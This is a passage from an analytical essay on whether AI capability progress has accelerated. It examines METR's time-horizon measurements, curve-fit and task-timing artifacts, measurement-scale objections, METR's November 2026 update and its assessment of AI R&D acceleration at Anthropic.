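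METR then recalculated the horizons without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks that mostly involve making something run faster or score higher. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time.

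Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The improvement therefore seems real, but it is on one kind of work. It also greatly affects the apparent pace. Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means a doubling every two months, but without it the rise is from five hours to a little over seven, which means a doubling about every five months.

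This is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the gap between two neighbouring points, but it is a weaker objection to the long trend, which covers dozens of models and horizons from seconds to hours.

### Curve fits and uncertain task lengths

The statistical model can also distort the newest part of the chart. If a strong AI model fails a few very short tasks, its fitted success curve becomes shallower to account for those failures, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

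To demonstrate this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its method, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

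The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Staff estimate the length of tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, just as the top score on a leaderboard usually includes some luck. An approximate correction, which METR stresses is very uncertain, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

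These adjustments mostly lower the newest points, so they would all reduce the measured acceleration. The effect is moderate. Suppose the horizon appears to double every four months for two years, or six doublings in all. Lowering the last point by 36% removes about 0.6 of a doubling, which raises the end-to-end doubling time to 4.5 months. That is still much shorter than METR's old figure of seven months.

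A separate reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this view of the slope. It accounted for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because these errors shift the horizons of old and new models by similar proportions.

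An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks do take an hour, but its 16-hour tasks really take eight. A measured rise from 1 hour to 16 over 16 months would look like four doublings, or one every four months, when there were really only three, or one every 5.3 months. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, and that a consistent error in estimating them could distort the acceleration it measured in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data.

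### Scales without natural units

Even with perfect timings, each doubling might not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve whose slope can vary.

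The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This probably strengthens the claim that progress sped up. The best models crossed most of the flat region in 2023 and 2024, before the period of fastest growth. If those doublings took little added ability, underlying ability grew more slowly in those years than the chart suggests, and the later acceleration was larger.

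In other cases the scale can create acceleration by itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes a simple model in which a task takes n steps, all of which have to succeed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses it to relate the time horizon to the error rate per step. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the length at which this equals one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

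With a 1% error rate per step, the horizon is 69 steps. It is 138 steps at 0.5% and 277 at 0.25%. The horizon doubles each time the error rate halves, but a plot of the success rate per step appears to level off, because the rate rises only from 99% to 99.5% and then 99.75%.

The model also fails in the other direction when agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common argument that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for a job lasting several weeks should also manage one lasting several months. Horizons would then grow faster and faster even if those skills improved steadily. METR considers this a good argument but warns that there is little data on the size of the effect. In one forecasting model, changing the assumption about this effect can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding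 from 2028 to 2050.

The mix of tasks also affects the horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a falling success curve can reflect both the risk of failing as a task goes on and differences between tasks, and that the curve alone cannot separate them. Suppose an agent has a steady 10% hourly failure rate on tidy tasks and a rate ten times higher on messy ones. On a test with equal numbers of both at every length, its success rate falls to 50% at 1.8 hours. If three quarters of the tasks are tidy, that happens at 4.1 hours, so the horizon more than doubles without any change in the agent. Whenever testers add tasks, they therefore need to recalculate the older models' horizons on the new set.

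*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the most general objection, which is that a claim about pace needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. No measure of AI ability has this property. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not whether one improvement was twice as big as another. On this view, "progress has sped up" has no clear meaning unless it refers to a particular measure.

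Using several measures reduces the problem but does not remove it, as the ECI scores of OpenAI's models show. Scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.2 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 5.8 points a year. They rose from 135.2 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 16.4 points a year. The reasoning models improved nearly three times as fast, in line with Epoch AI's result. But the two ranges of scores barely overlap, so if a point above 137 represents less progress than a point below it, part of the difference comes from the scale.

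Lewis's objection is strongest against exact multiples and claims about ability in general. A forecaster who cares about a particular outcome, such as agents finishing software jobs that take a person a month, can still ask whether agents are approaching it faster than before.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR revised its chart on November 20, 2026. The abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The new test suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, which should ease the shortage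 of long tasks.

METR's old doubling time of seven months means about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives tenfold yearly growth for an earlier version of the chart, which means 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.6 months. If models had kept to the old pace, better elicitation would have had to add the other 1.6 doublings, tripling the time horizon every year on top of anything it contributed to the old trend.

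Better scaffolds alone are unlikely to explain faster growth in time horizons. In METR's February 2026 comparison, Claude Code and Codex showed no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds. The comparison could have missed a 1.6-fold increase in horizons, but even that would be less than half the gain scaffolds would need to supply in a single year. Larger token budgets could have contributed more. In AISI's hacking tests, using 20 times as many tokens made horizons about seven times as long, but such a large increase in tokens is difficult to repeat every year.

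Elicitation could therefore explain some of the change in METR's trend, but probably not most of it. The main remaining uncertainties are the tasks and the time since METR last compared scaffolds. METR's chart is not a reference series, and its scaffold comparison covered only two models from 2025. Running a few models from 2023 to 2026 on the new tasks, with one scaffold and one set of token limits, would give a much better answer.

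The update also included tests of judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the view that training on checkable answers drives much of the acceleration. But they only show how well models do now, and models could be far behind people on judgment and still be catching up quickly. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would need to give the same tests to older models, and a test on which every model scores zero cannot show a trend. Weak elicitation may also have more effect on these tests, because developers have had less practice getting good judgment out of their models.

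Results from other fields raise a similar problem. METR reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, but that horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of work, found that 44% of the tasks people find easy were hard for agents, and concludes that trends in software carry over only partly. A horizon 50 times shorter can still double every four months, so these comparisons show a difference in level but not in pace.

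Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes closer to a comparison of pace, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's chart and the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. But four months is a short period, and the projections are estimates rather than measurements of the same models. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam's comparison gives strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real research work, but it is only weak evidence that the benchmark trend did not accelerate.

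### The assessment of Anthropic

METR had published a different kind of evidence two weeks earlier. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which use AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

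| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval does not account for the choice of method, which affects the result almost as much as chance does. If progress were now 1.1 times as fast as before, there would be practically no acceleration to explain.

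METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 comes from a change in measurement. The mix of benchmarks could also matter. Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics.

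A one-time jump could also explain part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, in April 2026, with no change in the rate of progress. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, because they continue to improve quickly after the jump. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

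But a jump and a faster trend can both be present. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. A jump can also easily inflate the slope, as Anthropic's figures from April show. The slope of Anthropic's index rose 1.9-fold with a break at Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, because the new line then covered only about two months and ended at Mythos.

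METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so it rules that out as a cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

None of this separates improvements in the model from better elicitation. The 80% describes who or what did the extra work, not whether that work went into training better weights, writing better scaffolds or finding better ways to use test-time compute. AI could have helped with all three, and an index made from benchmark scores would include gains from each.

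Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the missing items, which would have been especially useful for judging whether the weights improved faster. METR saw this material, which gives its conclusion more weight than the public figures alone would, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

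With the break placed at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's index grew 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after. For elicitation to explain the whole difference, it would have to add about 13 more points a year than it did before October 2025. Anthropic could check this by running two models from before that date and two from after it under both the old and the new test conditions, giving all four the same scaffolds, thinking settings and token limits within each set of conditions. If the newer models still improved at nearly twice the old rate under the old conditions, better elicitation could not be the main cause. Publishing only those scores would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.
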